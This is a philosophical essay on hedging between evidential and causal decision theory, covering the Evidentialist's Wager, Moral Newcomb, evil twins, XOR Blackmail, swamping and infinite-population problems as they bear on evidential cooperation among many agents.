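*Against Self-Location* (2024) gives a different reason not to raise one's credence in populous worlds merely because one exists. Arguments for raising it usually rely on a principle of indifference, under which an observer who doesn't know which of several people she is should treat the possibilities as equally likely. The paper denies that rationality alone requires this, drawing on Bertrand's paradox, in which the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if Alice might be one long-lived alien or any of ten short-lived ones,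 she would get different results by spreading her credence evenly over the aliens than by spreading it evenly over the hours they live.

If this criticism is right, Alice can't treat her existence as evidence that the universe is crowded. But a crowded universe still gets the same extra weight in her decision, because that weight depends only on how likely the universe is to be crowded, judged from outside, and on how many agents in a crowded one would choose as she does.

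## Weighing decision theories that disagree about whether the influence counts

Alice can average over views of influence to estimate how many agents will choose as she does, but under CDT that estimate has no bearing on what she should do. If she is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct, she also needs a way to weigh the two theories against each other.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, which appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2021, argue that an altruist in this position should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. Their argument has three premises:

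- She should give EDT some credence, because intelligent and well-informed philosophers still disagree about it.
- More is at stake if EDT is correct, because her choice is then evidence about what many similar agents do. Under CDT, only the effects of her own act count.
- She should hedge. If much more is at stake according to one theory, and her credence in it isn't too much lower, she should choose the option that it favours.

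Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Treutlein, three of the paper's authors, had each thought of the argument independently of MacAskill. In *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (2018), Treutlein had already proposed three wagers in favour of letting ECL guide one's actions. The argument applies only to altruists, but it works for both FDT and EDT.

### Moral Newcomb

The paper's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A contains one dose. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected you to take only box B, and none if she expected you to take both. Her predictions are right 99% of the time.

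Under EDT, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives, so taking only box B is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B, whatever box B contains.

The simplest way to combine these figures is to average each option's expected values under the two theories, weighted by one's credence in each theory. This average is the option's meta expected value. If no other agents are involved, Alice should take one box when her credence in EDT is above about 10%.

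Now suppose her credence in EDT is only 1%. The 8.8 lives at stake under EDT count for 0.088, and the one life at stake under CDT counts for 0.99, so she should take both boxes. EDT's stakes would have to be more than 11.25 times as large for her to take only one.

Other agents can make up the difference. Suppose N of them face the same kind of problem and share her values, and her taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same. Under EDT, the stakes are then

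8.8 × (1 + 0.01 × N) lives

With 1,025 agents this comes to 99 lives, and the two theories exactly balance. With one more, she should take one box. The same calculation gives the number of agents needed at other credences and with much weaker influence:

| Credence in EDT | Lives that must be at stake under EDT | Agents needed at influence 0.01 | Agents needed at influence 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
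| 10% | 9 | 3 | 228 |
| 5% | 19 | 116 | 11,591 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,025 | 102,500 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 11,253 | 1.1 million |

MacAskill and colleagues consider these requirements modest. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives of normal length, and his estimates are far higher if people settle space or live as digital minds. The requirements would be roughly met if one in ten trillion of those 10^16 people faced a similar problem and had a 0.01 link with Alice.

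But only her usable influence counts here. If she takes one box because of the Wager, her act is evidence mainly about people who are also undecided between the theories, and they may be far fewer than the people who resemble her in other ways.

### Why hedge at all

MacAskill and colleagues give three arguments against the view that Alice should do what the correct decision theory recommends, no matter how unsure she is about which theory is correct.

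In some cases, one theory is indifferent between the options. Suppose Alice can take both boxes or only box B. Box A contains $980,000, and box B contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only box B. If the predictor is 99% reliable, both options have an expected value of $990,000 under EDT, while under CDT taking both boxes is $980,000 better. Even with 90% credence in EDT, Alice should surely take both, since that is much better under CDT and no worse under EDT. If box A is empty instead, CDT is indifferent, while under EDT taking only box B is $980,000 better. She should then take only box B, even with 90% credence in CDT.

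In another pair of cases, the theories recommend different choices, and much more is at stake according to one than the other. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. In the first case, the closed box may contain a million doses of the cure, and the open box contains a stick of gum. In the second, the closed box may contain a million doses and a stick of gum, and the open box contains another million doses. An EDT agent takes only the closed box in both cases, and a CDT agent takes both boxes. But intuitively, one should take only the closed box in the first case, where only a stick of gum is at stake according to CDT, and both boxes in the second, where only a stick of gum is at stake according to EDT. The paper also reports a study by its authors and others in which people were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem when more was at stake according to EDT.

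The last argument concerns the value of information. Before Alice chooses in Moral Newcomb, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. It costs $5 to read, and she will forget the contents afterwards. Under EDT, paying $5 and then taking one box is worse than taking one box immediately, and under CDT the same is true of taking both boxes. So if Alice should simply follow the correct theory, she should not pay to read the book. Yet refusing to spend $5 seems reckless when lives depend on the answer.

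These arguments support different conclusions. The indifference cases and the book show only that what Alice ought to do depends in some sense on her uncertainty. She could accept that and still follow the theory she finds most credible, using the other only to break ties. The case for letting a less credible theory determine her choice rests mainly on intuitions like those about the gum. The study shows that people have such intuitions, but not that the intuitions are right.

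MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, originally used the idea of hedging to argue for CDT rather than EDT. He discussed two well-known cases. In one, Susan wants to smoke and believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer but that a single condition causes both. In the other, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Many people think Susan should smoke but Paul should not press the button, and MacAskill argued that uncertainty about decision theory makes sense of both judgements. If it does, Paul's case is weaker evidence against CDT than it seems. Hedging can therefore make CDT more credible while also giving an altruist reason to act against its recommendations.

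### One scale for both theories

Comparing 8.8 lives under EDT with one life under CDT assumes that a life counts equally in both calculations. People who are unsure about morality often cannot make such comparisons. Suppose someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and is torn between a theory that considers only consequences and one that forbids the sacrifice. Neither theory determines how the wrong of killing one person compares with the loss of the other five.

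MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is easier for decision theories, because these take an agent's values as given. Each theory multiplies the value of every possible outcome by a probability and adds up the results:

- Evidential expected value: Σ P(O|A) × V(O)
- Causal expected value: Σ P(A ⇒ O) × V(O)

V(O) is the value of outcome O. P(O|A) is the probability of O given that the agent does A, while P(A ⇒ O) is the probability that O would happen if she did A. The two decision theories disagree about which probability to use but not about V. If Alice gets her values from a moral theory, that theory supplies V for both.

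If she doesn't, we have to work out her values from her preferences. The philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem that derives an agent's probabilities and values from what she prefers, and what she considers more likely, under various suppositions. EDT and CDT handle most suppositions differently, but they agree about supposing something trivially true, so values derived from that case alone are the same for both.

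One objection is that this choice of scale biases the comparison toward EDT. A similar problem arises for average and total utilitarianism, which judge a population by its average and total welfare respectively. If the two views are stipulated to have equal stakes in a world with one person, then in a world with n people, an extra unit of welfare for everyone matters n times as much on the total view as on the average view. Someone hedging between the two views would then nearly always follow the total view. One reply is that the cases differ, because links between agents can also make the stakes lower for EDT than for CDT.

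Even if the scale were wrong by a constant factor, a larger population could make up for it. With a 1% credence in EDT, Alice would need 112,400 agents instead of 1,025 if a life under EDT counted for only a hundredth of a life under CDT. A dispute about the scale therefore affects the decision in much the same way as a dispute about how credible EDT is.

### Evil twins and anti-correlated agents

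In a case called Evil Twin, box A contains $10,000 for charity. Box B contains $20,000 for charity if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take only box B. Your evil twin faces the same problem with half the amounts and always chooses as you do. He gives his money to an "anti-charity", where each dollar cancels a dollar given to your charity.

Without the twin, taking one box is better under EDT by $19,800 − $10,200 = $9,600. If you take one box, the twin does too, which gives him $4,800 more to do harm with. So only $4,800 is at stake under EDT, compared with $10,000 under CDT. Extending the case to more twins, all with half-sized boxes, gives very different results:

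| Your twins | Better option under EDT | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|---|
| None | One box, by $9,600 | 51% |
| One evil twin | One box, by $4,800 | 68% |
| Two evil twins | Neither | CDT decides |
| Ten evil twins | Both boxes, by $38,400 | Both theories favour taking both |
| Ten good twins, who share your values | One box, by $57,600 | 15% |

Evil twins make the same choices as you but have opposite values. An anti-correlated agent is less likely to do something if you do it. If such an agent shares your values, it has the same effect as an evil twin, because your taking one box is evidence that it takes both. If it has the opposite values, the anti-correlation works in your favour.

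Suppose that in Moral Newcomb, 2,000 agents each become one percentage point more likely to take one box if Alice does, and 5,000 each become one point less likely. All of them share her values. Under EDT, taking one box then saves about 255 fewer lives in expectation than taking both, since 8.8 × (1 + 20 − 50) ≈ −255. Alice should therefore take both boxes even if she is certain of EDT.

MacAskill and colleagues do not regard this as a counterexample, because they claim only that an altruist should act in line with EDT, and here EDT also recommends taking both boxes. CDT decides the matter only if the links cancel out almost exactly, which they think would be a striking coincidence in a large population.

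### Whether the links cancel out

Critics of the Wager reply that even if exact balance is unlikely, that gives Alice no evidence about which side is larger. If she tosses a coin 1,001 times, the numbers of heads and tails cannot be equal, but she still has no reason to bet on heads. EDT uses her own probabilities, so if she thinks an imbalance is equally likely in either direction, the possible effects cancel in her expectation, and the stakes under EDT are no higher than if she were alone.

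This is a good reply to the claim about coincidence, but it works only if Alice's expectation is very close to balanced. Suppose she knows that there are a million more agents on one side than on the other, and that each has a link of strength 0.01 with her. If she is 51% confident that the agents who favour taking one box are the majority, she expects 200 more of them to follow her than to work against her. That puts nearly 1,800 lives at stake under EDT. At 49% confidence, almost as much is at stake in the opposite direction. So the Wager can give Alice's opinion about the balance enormous importance, even if it is barely more than a hunch.

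The critics expect balance mainly because of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goals. Agents who reason well, and so reason somewhat as Alice does, may be more likely to survive, but sharing her values doesn't obviously help an agent survive. Digital minds could also have very strange values.

Oesterheld replies that agents whose links with us are helpful are probably more common. Evolution might not lead agents to agree about whether rooms look better in red or green, he argues, but it should lead most of them to prefer happiness to suffering. Alice also knows of at least one agent, herself, who has her values and reasons as she does, and of none who reasons like her but has the opposite values. If agents who reason like her also tend to share her values, that strengthens the case for taking one box in Moral Newcomb, though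 in ECL it would be a reason not to cooperate with strangers.

Agents can also have different values without having opposite ones. A digital mind that only wants paperclips is not an evil twin, because what it does with its boxes is neither good nor bad from Alice's point of view. Agents with exactly opposite values might arise through malice or extortion, but it is hard to see why they would be common. In a large group, a typical member cannot be strongly anti-correlated with the rest. One prominent critic eventually agreed that the odds should not be even.

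Another argument is that evil twins stop being linked with Alice once anyone learns which side is larger. Suppose 60% of her twins are good and 40% are evil, and all of them investigate. Alice and the good twins learn that agents with their values are in the majority, while the evil twins learn that agents with theirs are in the minority. The two sides then have different evidence, so Alice's choice may no longer be evidence about what the evil twins do. But part of the link could survive if only some of the reasoning is shared, or if the evidence is misleading.

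### Uncertainty about hedging itself

To calculate meta expected value, Alice needs a second-order theory, a theory about how to act when unsure between decision theories. She could also be unsure which second-order theory is right. A rival to hedging is My Favourite Theory, on which she should follow the decision theory she finds most credible and ignore the stakes.

Suppose she gives CDT 90% credence, and much more is at stake under EDT. Hedging by maximising meta expected value leads her to take one box, while My Favourite Theory leads her to take both. If she also gives My Favourite Theory 60% credence and hedging 40%, she needs a third-order theory to choose between them. Applying My Favourite Theory again leads her to take both boxes. Hedging again might lead her to take one, but only if she can compare the stakes under the two second-order theories, and My Favourite Theory doesn't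 define any stakes. She could also be unsure about the third-order theory, and so on without end.

She could stop the regress at any level where every plausible theory gave the same answer, but nothing guarantees that such a level exists. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They therefore present their main conclusion as conditional: if one ought to hedge, one should generally do what EDT recommends.

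The meaning of "ought" in this claim is also unclear. When people are uncertain about morality, philosophers often distinguish what they morally ought to do, according to the correct moral theory, from what it would be rational for them to do given their uncertainty. But decision theories are already about what is rational. If CDT is correct, taking both boxes is the rational choice, and it is puzzling how taking only one could also be rational.

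One way to avoid this is to treat "evidential utilitarianism" and "causal utilitarianism" as two moral theories with the same account of what is valuable but different accounts of how a person should pursue it. Alice is then uncertain about morality, and the usual distinction applies. This may work for someone whose only aim is to do good, as in most discussions of ECL, but it doesn't help if Alice is deciding how to spend her money on herself.

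### Whether EDT deserves any credence

The Wager needs only a small credence in EDT, but some critics think EDT deserves none. In *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies*, Heighn calls the XOR Blackmail problem perhaps the clearest counterexample to EDT.

Alice hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs or lies finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if, and only if, exactly one of the following holds:

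- The rumour is false, and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter.
- The rumour is true, and she will not pay him.

Alice gets the letter. If she pays, it follows that she has no termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she doesn't, it follows that she has them and loses $1,000,000. Under EDT she should therefore pay. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, so under CDT she should refuse.

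The cost of paying is clearer if one compares people who would pay with people who would refuse, before any letters go out. Suppose 1% of houses have termites. People who would refuse lose $1,000,000 in 1% of cases, an average of $10,000. People who would pay have termites just as often but don't get a letter when they do. When they don't have termites, they get a letter and pay $1,000. Their average loss is $10,990. The extra $990 only means that they get letters when their houses are free of termites, whereas people who would refuse get letters when their houses have them.

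One of Heighn's opponents defends paying by arguing that once Alice has the letter, either she pays and has no termites or she refuses and has them, and the first is clearly better. EDT would also have recommended that she bind herself in advance never to pay, if she could. She would also refuse under the version of EDT in which agents don't update on their observations, because a policy of paying, judged before any letter arrives, costs her $990 on average.

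XOR Blackmail is a problem for hedging as well as for EDT. After the letter arrives, paying is $999,000 better than refusing under ordinary EDT and $1,000 worse under CDT. Someone who maximises meta expected value will therefore pay if her credence in ordinary EDT is above 0.1%. If paying is obviously wrong, either she should be more than 99.9% confident that ordinary EDT is false or she should not hedge in this way.

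Every decision theory seems to give the wrong answer somewhere, so a single apparent counterexample can hardly reduce our credence in a theory to zero. CDT has trouble even with "fair" problems, which reward or punish agents for what they choose and not for which theory they follow. So does EDT if XOR Blackmail is fair, as Heighn thinks. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that Newcomb's problem supports CDT but thinks examples by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support EDT.

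In one of Ahmed's examples, Bob offers Alice two bets on whether the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | It was | It was not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +$10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2** | +$1 | −$10 |

Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist must take Bet 1, because it pays more whatever the past was like and she can't change the past. But if she takes it, the past did not make her take Bet 2, so she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, she wins $1. Some defenders of causal decision theory dispute whether this is a genuine decision problem.

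Kment concludes that neither theory handles every case and proposes a third, which evaluates an act by how likely a good outcome is if the agent does it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect stays as it actually is. Others have tried to show that the two theories agree once an agent has thought hard enough about her own choice. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines a recent version of this approach and argues that it still needs questionable assumptions. If that is right, Alice can't avoid weighing the theories just by deliberating longer.

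Comparing the payoffs that each theory's followers get doesn't settle the dispute either. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up richer, which seems to favour EDT. But in a version that Wolfgang Schwarz describes, where both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT agents both take two boxes and find only $1,000, while FDT agents take one and generally find $1,000,000. Schwarz also cites a betting game in which CDT agents do better than EDT agents. Conitzer likewise attributes the guaranteed loss in his version of Sleeping Beauty to EDT rather than to the halfer's probabilities.

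There may be no neutral test of which decision theory is correct. Judging theories by how well they achieve an agent's goals requires first deciding whether "achieve" means causing good outcomes or being evidence of them, which is what the theories disagree about. This makes it hard to know what claim a 1% credence in EDT is about, or what evidence should change that credence.

Alice could also abandon EDT and still accept a version of the Wager based on FDT, which recommends cooperating with one's copies but not paying the blackmailer. If 8.8 lives are at stake for each agent under FDT, then with 1% credence in FDT she needs only eleven exact copies to justify taking one box. But FDT has no precise formulation for agents who are merely similar. It may not count the many weak links that the original argument relies on, in which case strangers might add much less to the stakes than they do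 under EDT.

### Hedging in the million-agent model

The Wager is an argument for following EDT, but following EDT does not always mean cooperating. In the million-agent model, cooperating costs Alice $0.97 under CDT. The stakes under EDT depend on the population's size and on which views of her influence she has averaged over.

| What Alice believes about her influence | Better option under EDT | Credence in EDT needed to cooperate |
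|---|---|---|
| Certain of the broad view | Cooperate, by $9.33 | 9.4% |
| 20% broad, 80% fragile | Cooperate, by $0.94 | 51% |
| The same, with a hundred times as many agents | Cooperate, by about $190 | 0.5% |
| 90% broad, 10% value-bound | Defect, by $8.13 | Both theories favour defecting |

Her doubts about influence reduce what is at stake under EDT, but not the $0.97 at stake under CDT. With 20% credence in the broad view and a million agents, hedging would lead her to cooperate only if she thought EDT more likely than not, so she would no longer cooperate on the basis of a theory she finds less credible. In the last row, hedging can't lead her to cooperate, because EDT also favours defecting.

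With a hundred times as many agents, a credence of 0.5% in EDT is enough to make her cooperate. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) discusses a similar problem with the corresponding rule for moral uncertainty, under which very improbable claims can dominate a decision if enough is at stake.

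## When averaging breaks down: swamping, infinite populations and vague estimates

So far Alice has multiplied what is at stake on each theory or view by her credence in it and added up the results. This method stops giving sensible guidance when a tiny credence in vast influence outweighs everything else, when there are infinitely many agents, or when she cannot defend any particular estimate of her influence.

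### A tiny credence that decides everything

With 1% credence in EDT, Alice should take one box in Moral Newcomb if more than 1,025 other agents each have a 0.01 link with her. If there are a million such agents, about 88,009 lives are at stake under EDT, compared with one under CDT. She should then take one box even if her credence in EDT were only 0.1% or 0.01%, and the answer changes only below about 0.0011%. Her credence in EDT hardly affects what she should do, which is the sign of swamping.

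As MacAskill and colleagues mention, Robert Nozick proposed in 1993 that EDT and CDT both have force, and that their weights should measure this force instead of credence. His proposal doesn't help here, because a small weight multiplied by enormous stakes still dominates the sum.

Having little influence over each agent doesn't by itself cause swamping. Oesterheld gives the analogy of a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains about a thousand blue balls. Likewise, if Alice has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being linked with each of a million agents, she is almost certainly linked with about a thousand of them. But if she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being linked with all of them and is otherwise linked with none, she almost certainly influences nobody, even though the expected number of links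 is still a thousand.

Doubt about EDT works like the second case, because if EDT is false, none of the links count. Adding agents raises the stakes without making the links more likely to count. Some proponents of ECL agree that it would be unreasonable for someone nearly certain of CDT to act on such a wager, but they don't think anyone should be that certain.

### Other ways to combine the theories

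On My Favourite Theory, Alice takes both boxes however many agents there are, because she finds CDT most credible. This prevents swamping, but it has the serious drawback of ignoring the size of the stakes. With 51% credence in CDT, she would take both boxes even if CDT favoured doing so by only a stick of gum and a million lives were at stake under EDT.

Her choice would also depend on how she counts theories. Suppose she has 40% credence in EDT and 60% in CDT, so she follows CDT. She then learns that CDT comes in three versions and gives each 20%. EDT is now her favourite theory, even though all three versions of CDT still recommend taking both boxes.

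She could also rescale the theories so that each has equal influence before she weights them by credence. She can divide each theory's values for the options by the range between the best and the worst, or she can equalise the variance, which measures how widely the options' values are spread around their average. With only two options, both methods make the stakes equal, so she again takes both boxes. In any two-option case, rescaling gives the same result as following the more credible theory, unless a theory is indifferent between the options.

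Rescaling gives strange results when two options are almost equally good under one theory. In the case with $980,000 in box A and up to $1,000,000 in box B, both options are equally good under EDT. There is no difference to rescale, so Alice follows CDT and takes both boxes. If box A contains one dollar less, taking only box B becomes $1 better under EDT. With 90% credence in EDT, Alice should now take only box B, because after rescaling that dollar counts as much as the $979,999 at stake under CDT.

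An option she would never choose can also change what she should do. Suppose that in Moral Newcomb she could also destroy 1,000 existing doses. The range is then about 1,000 lives under both theories, and the difference between taking one box and taking two is about 0.9% of the range under EDT and 0.1% under CDT. She should take one box if her credence in EDT is above about 10%, compared with 50% without the extra option.

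After rescaling, someone with 1% credence in EDT still takes both boxes, no matter how many agents are linked with her. If the linked agents all face the same three options, they multiply every difference between those options under EDT by the same factor, which rescaling cancels. Rescaling therefore removes the Wager's whole reason for favouring EDT. She could avoid this by rescaling over all the decisions she might ever face, so that decisions with unusually many linked agents still count for more.

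Alice could also imagine a parliament whose delegates represent the theories in proportion to her credence in them. Because she has 1% credence in EDT, the parliament has one EDT delegate and 99 CDT delegates. If they vote only on Moral Newcomb, the CDT delegates win and she takes both boxes.

Bargaining over several decisions can give a different result. Suppose she will face Moral Newcomb 200 times, once with a million linked agents and 199 times with none. If the delegates can't agree, a lottery settles each decision, with a 1% chance that EDT wins. The EDT delegate offers to give up the 199 decisions without linked agents in return for the one with a million. The CDT delegates accept because, under CDT, the deal loses only one life, while the lotteries would lose two in expectation. Under EDT, the deal raises the expected gain from about 898 lives to 88,009.

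Alice then takes one box where it matters most under EDT, and both boxes everywhere else. Nobody has to compare a life under EDT with a life under CDT, since each side considers only its own gains. But the result depends on the agenda and on what happens if the talks fail. With only 50 decisions, the lottery would lose half a life under CDT, so the CDT delegates would reject the deal. They would also reject it if a majority vote settled disagreements.

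The table compares the methods at 1% credence in EDT, with a link of 0.01 to each of the other agents.

| Method | No linked agents | A million linked agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the stakes | Both boxes | One box |
| My Favourite Theory | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Equal range or variance | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Parliament, this decision only | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Parliament, with the 200-decision deal | Both boxes | One box |

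### Why factual estimates are different

Rescaling makes most sense when two theories have no common unit of value. But rival estimates of influence share a unit, because Alice measures the stakes in the same terms, such as dollars or lives, under each estimate.

Suppose an agent can pay $1,000 to insure a $200,000 house that has a 1% chance of burning down. The expected loss from fire is $2,000, so the insurance is worth buying. If she rescaled the two possibilities to have equal stakes, the 99% chance of no fire would outweigh the 1% chance of fire, and she would never insure anything against an unlikely disaster.

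The same mistake would change her choice in the million-agent model. With 20% credence in the broad view of her influence and 80% in the fragile view, cooperating is better by $0.94 on average under EDT. If she rescaled the views, the fragile view would outweigh the broad one and she would defect, because rescaling discards the information that the broad view implies larger gains.

Whether she should rescale EDT and CDT therefore depends on whether they share a scale. If MacAskill and colleagues are right that they do, rescaling discards a real difference between the theories, just as it would discard the difference between the loss from a fire and the cost of an insurance premium.

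Factual estimates can cause swamping too. A tiny credence in an enormous population may determine what Alice does, and she can't fix this by rescaling. She could ignore every possibility less likely than one in a million, but the result would depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. If there were 1,000 ways to have vast influence, each with a probability of one in 2,000,000, she would ignore them all, even though their combined probability is one in 2,000.

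It is more useful to look for improbable views that support the opposite conclusion, as the value-bound view did when Alice added it to the broad and fragile views.

### Infinitely many agents

If the universe is infinite, as Chi and Aldred allow, and every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs in infinitely many places, Alice has infinitely many exact copies facing the same choice. This makes the calculation fail, even though having more copies might seem to strengthen the case for following EDT.

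MacAskill and colleagues compare two worlds, each with infinitely many copies of Alice. In the first, Alice and all her copies take one box and save ten lives each. In the second, they all take both boxes and save one life each. In the ordinary arithmetic of infinite numbers, both totals are the same, so EDT seems to be indifferent between the two choices. ECL has the same problem, since raising infinitely many agents' gains from $1 to $10 each leaves the total unchanged.

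CDT doesn't avoid the problem if Alice judges worlds by their total value. One more life adds nothing to an infinite total either.

One solution is a principle called Catching Up, based on work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. Under this principle, the first world is better if, beyond some size, every sphere centred on Alice contains more value in the first world than in the second. A sphere with ten copies contains 100 saved lives in the first world and ten in the second. With 1,000 copies, the figures are 10,000 and 1,000. The first world also has more saved lives in every larger sphere, so it is better.

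Anti-correlated agents complicate this, because which world is ahead can change as the sphere grows. Suppose they each save one life in the first world, where Alice and her correlated agents each save ten, and the numbers are reversed in the second. The first world's lead in a sphere is then nine lives for each correlated agent minus nine for each anti-correlated one. With 40 correlated and 60 anti-correlated agents, the first world is 180 lives behind. In a larger sphere with 6,000 correlated and 4,000 anti-correlated agents, it is 18,000 ahead.

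Catching Up requires a lead in one large sphere to last in every larger one. If the majority kept switching as the sphere grew, the principle would not rank the two worlds. MacAskill and colleagues think that anyone who accepts that correlated agents are more common in a finite universe should also assume that the lead lasts.

The assumption is reasonable if the universe is much the same everywhere and correlated agents are even slightly more common. Suppose 51% of agents are correlated and 49% anti-correlated, and they are scattered independently. Among a million agents, the expected surplus of correlated agents is 20,000, and chance typically shifts it by only about 1,000. The expected surplus grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the chance variation grows only with its square root, so correlated agents eventually stay in the majority permanently. If the two kinds are equally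 common, the majority keeps switching between them forever.

### Comparing acts in an infinite universe

Alice doesn't know for certain which world each of her possible acts goes with, so Frank Arntzenius suggested comparing expected value instead of actual value. Under his principle, Expected Catching Up, one act is better than another if it has more expected value in every sphere larger than some size.

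At 1% credence in EDT, one-boxing has the higher meta expected value once a sphere contains more than 1,025 linked agents. At 0.001%, it takes about 1.1 million. In an infinite universe, a large enough sphere will contain as many as needed, so Alice should take one box at any credence in EDT above zero. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this result doesn't depend on the exact hedging rule or scale between the theories, so long as a finite difference in stakes can outweigh a low credence. The drawback is complete swamping, where a credence of one in a trillion leads to the same choice as a credence of 50%.

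Alice's credences in different views of her influence still matter, because several views can have unlimited stakes. Suppose she is certain of EDT and divides her credence between the broad and fragile views. In an infinite universe with the same proportions of values, the dollar she can take directly becomes irrelevant, and she needs only about 1.8% credence in the broad view to justify cooperating, down from about 11%. She still needs some credence in the broad view because, even on the fragile view, she influences infinitely many agents who share her values.

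Expected Catching Up conflicts with another plausible principle, Pareto. According to Pareto, if two worlds contain the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, the first is at least as good, and if someone is also better off in the first, it is better. So moving people around without changing how well off anyone is makes a world neither better nor worse.

Yet moving people can reverse Catching Up's verdict. Suppose a change benefits infinitely many people by one unit each and harms infinitely many others by the same amount. If there are two winners for every loser in each large sphere, the change is an improvement. Because both groups are infinite, rearranging the same people could give two losers for every winner. The change would then make things worse, even though it affects each person as before. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar rearrangement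 in Moral Newcomb, in which the people saved by anti-correlated agents are all closer to Alice than those saved by correlated agents. Expected Catching Up then favours taking both boxes.

Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that someone who accepts Pareto and a few other plausible assumptions must treat many infinite worlds as incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the Wager. Avoiding incomparability is a reason to prefer such a view only if incomparability is worse than letting people's locations matter.

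Keeping Pareto could even make the argument count against EDT. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more person and harms nobody, so it is better by Pareto, provided its effects don't spread any further. Under EDT, one choice goes with better results for people near correlated agents and worse results for people near anti-correlated ones, so Pareto doesn't rank the options. If Alice has no other way to compare them, she can rank them only under CDT.

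Nick Bostrom has proposed another way to compare infinite totals, using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. Ten lives per copy then total ten times as much as one life per copy, and Alice can multiply both totals by probabilities. This approach also supports the Wager, though Arntzenius has raised difficulties for it.

Alice could also give less weight to value that is farther away. Suppose there is one linked agent at each unit of distance, and value loses 0.1% of its weight per unit. Infinitely many agents then count for 999, just short of the 1,025 she needs to take one box at 1% credence in EDT. At 0.01% per unit they count for 9,999, which is enough. Her choice would therefore depend on the discount rate, and few people think distance itself is a good reason to care less.

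### When no single estimate is defensible

Alice can also run into trouble with a finite population if her estimate is vague. Suppose she has reason to think that her influence ratio is between 1 and 10, but no reason to prefer any figure in that range. In the million-agent model, the break-even ratio is just under 3 once she includes her own dollar, so the correct choice depends on where in the range her ratio falls. The vagueness would not matter if her range were 1 to 2.5, because cooperating would be better throughout.

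She also has to say which influence is vague. In the first version below, her influence over each stranger is 0.001, and her influence over agents who share her values is between 0.001 and 0.01. In the second, her influence over agents who share her values is 0.002, and her influence over strangers is between 0.0002 and 0.002. In both versions, her influence over agents who share her values is between 1 and 10 times her influence over strangers.

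| Version | Defect, ratio 1 | Cooperate, ratio 1 | Defect, ratio 10 | Cooperate, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over her own side is vague | $11.00 | $30.03 | $100.99 | $32.73 |
| Influence over strangers is vague | $21.00 | $60.03 | $21.00 | $6.57 |

She could make a single best guess by taking the midpoint of the vague influence. The ratio is then 5.5 in the first version, so she should defect, and about 1.8 in the second, so she should cooperate. The answer therefore depends on which quantity she takes the midpoint of, even though taking the midpoint looks neutral.

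A cautious person might compare the worst cases instead. In the first version, the worst result is $30.03 from cooperating and $11.00 from defecting, so she should cooperate. In the second, it is $6.57 from cooperating and $21.00 from defecting, so she should defect. This assumes that the contributions the model leaves out, from agents who act the same way whatever she does, are equal on every estimate.

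She could also minimise her greatest possible regret, meaning how much worse her choice could turn out to be than the alternative. In the first version, her greatest possible regret is $68.26 if she cooperates and $19.03 if she defects. In the second, it is $14.43 if she cooperates and $39.03 if she defects.

| Rule | Own side vague | Strangers vague |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint as best guess | Defect | Cooperate |
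| Best worst case | Cooperate | Defect |
| Smallest possible regret | Defect | Cooperate |
| Any act not beaten on every estimate | Either | Either |

The last rule, maximality, is used when Alice represents her beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of one, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. She considers one act better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Here, cooperating is better under some and defecting under others, so both are permissible.

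Finding two acts incomparable is different from being indifferent between them. An extra dollar for cooperating would settle the matter if Alice thought the acts were exactly equally good, but it changes little if they are incomparable. In the first version of the model, cooperating would still be more than $67 worse at a ratio of 10, and she would need a bonus of over $68.26 to make it better on every estimate.

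A low credence in EDT doesn't necessarily protect her from this. Suppose she has 1% credence in EDT and there are 100 million agents instead of a million, with the vague influence over her own side unchanged. Her average over both theories then ranges from about $19 in favour of cooperating to $68 in favour of defecting, which is as wide as the range she would face with a million agents if she were certain of EDT.

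### Is suspending judgement justified?

Some people object that Alice has to choose anyway, so she may as well use her best guess. But she can choose without believing that her choice has the better expected consequences. Another objection is that skilled forecasters who give precise probabilities for hard geopolitical questions do better than chance. We can check this against their track records, but nobody has a track record of predicting how distant aliens respond to arguments about correlation.

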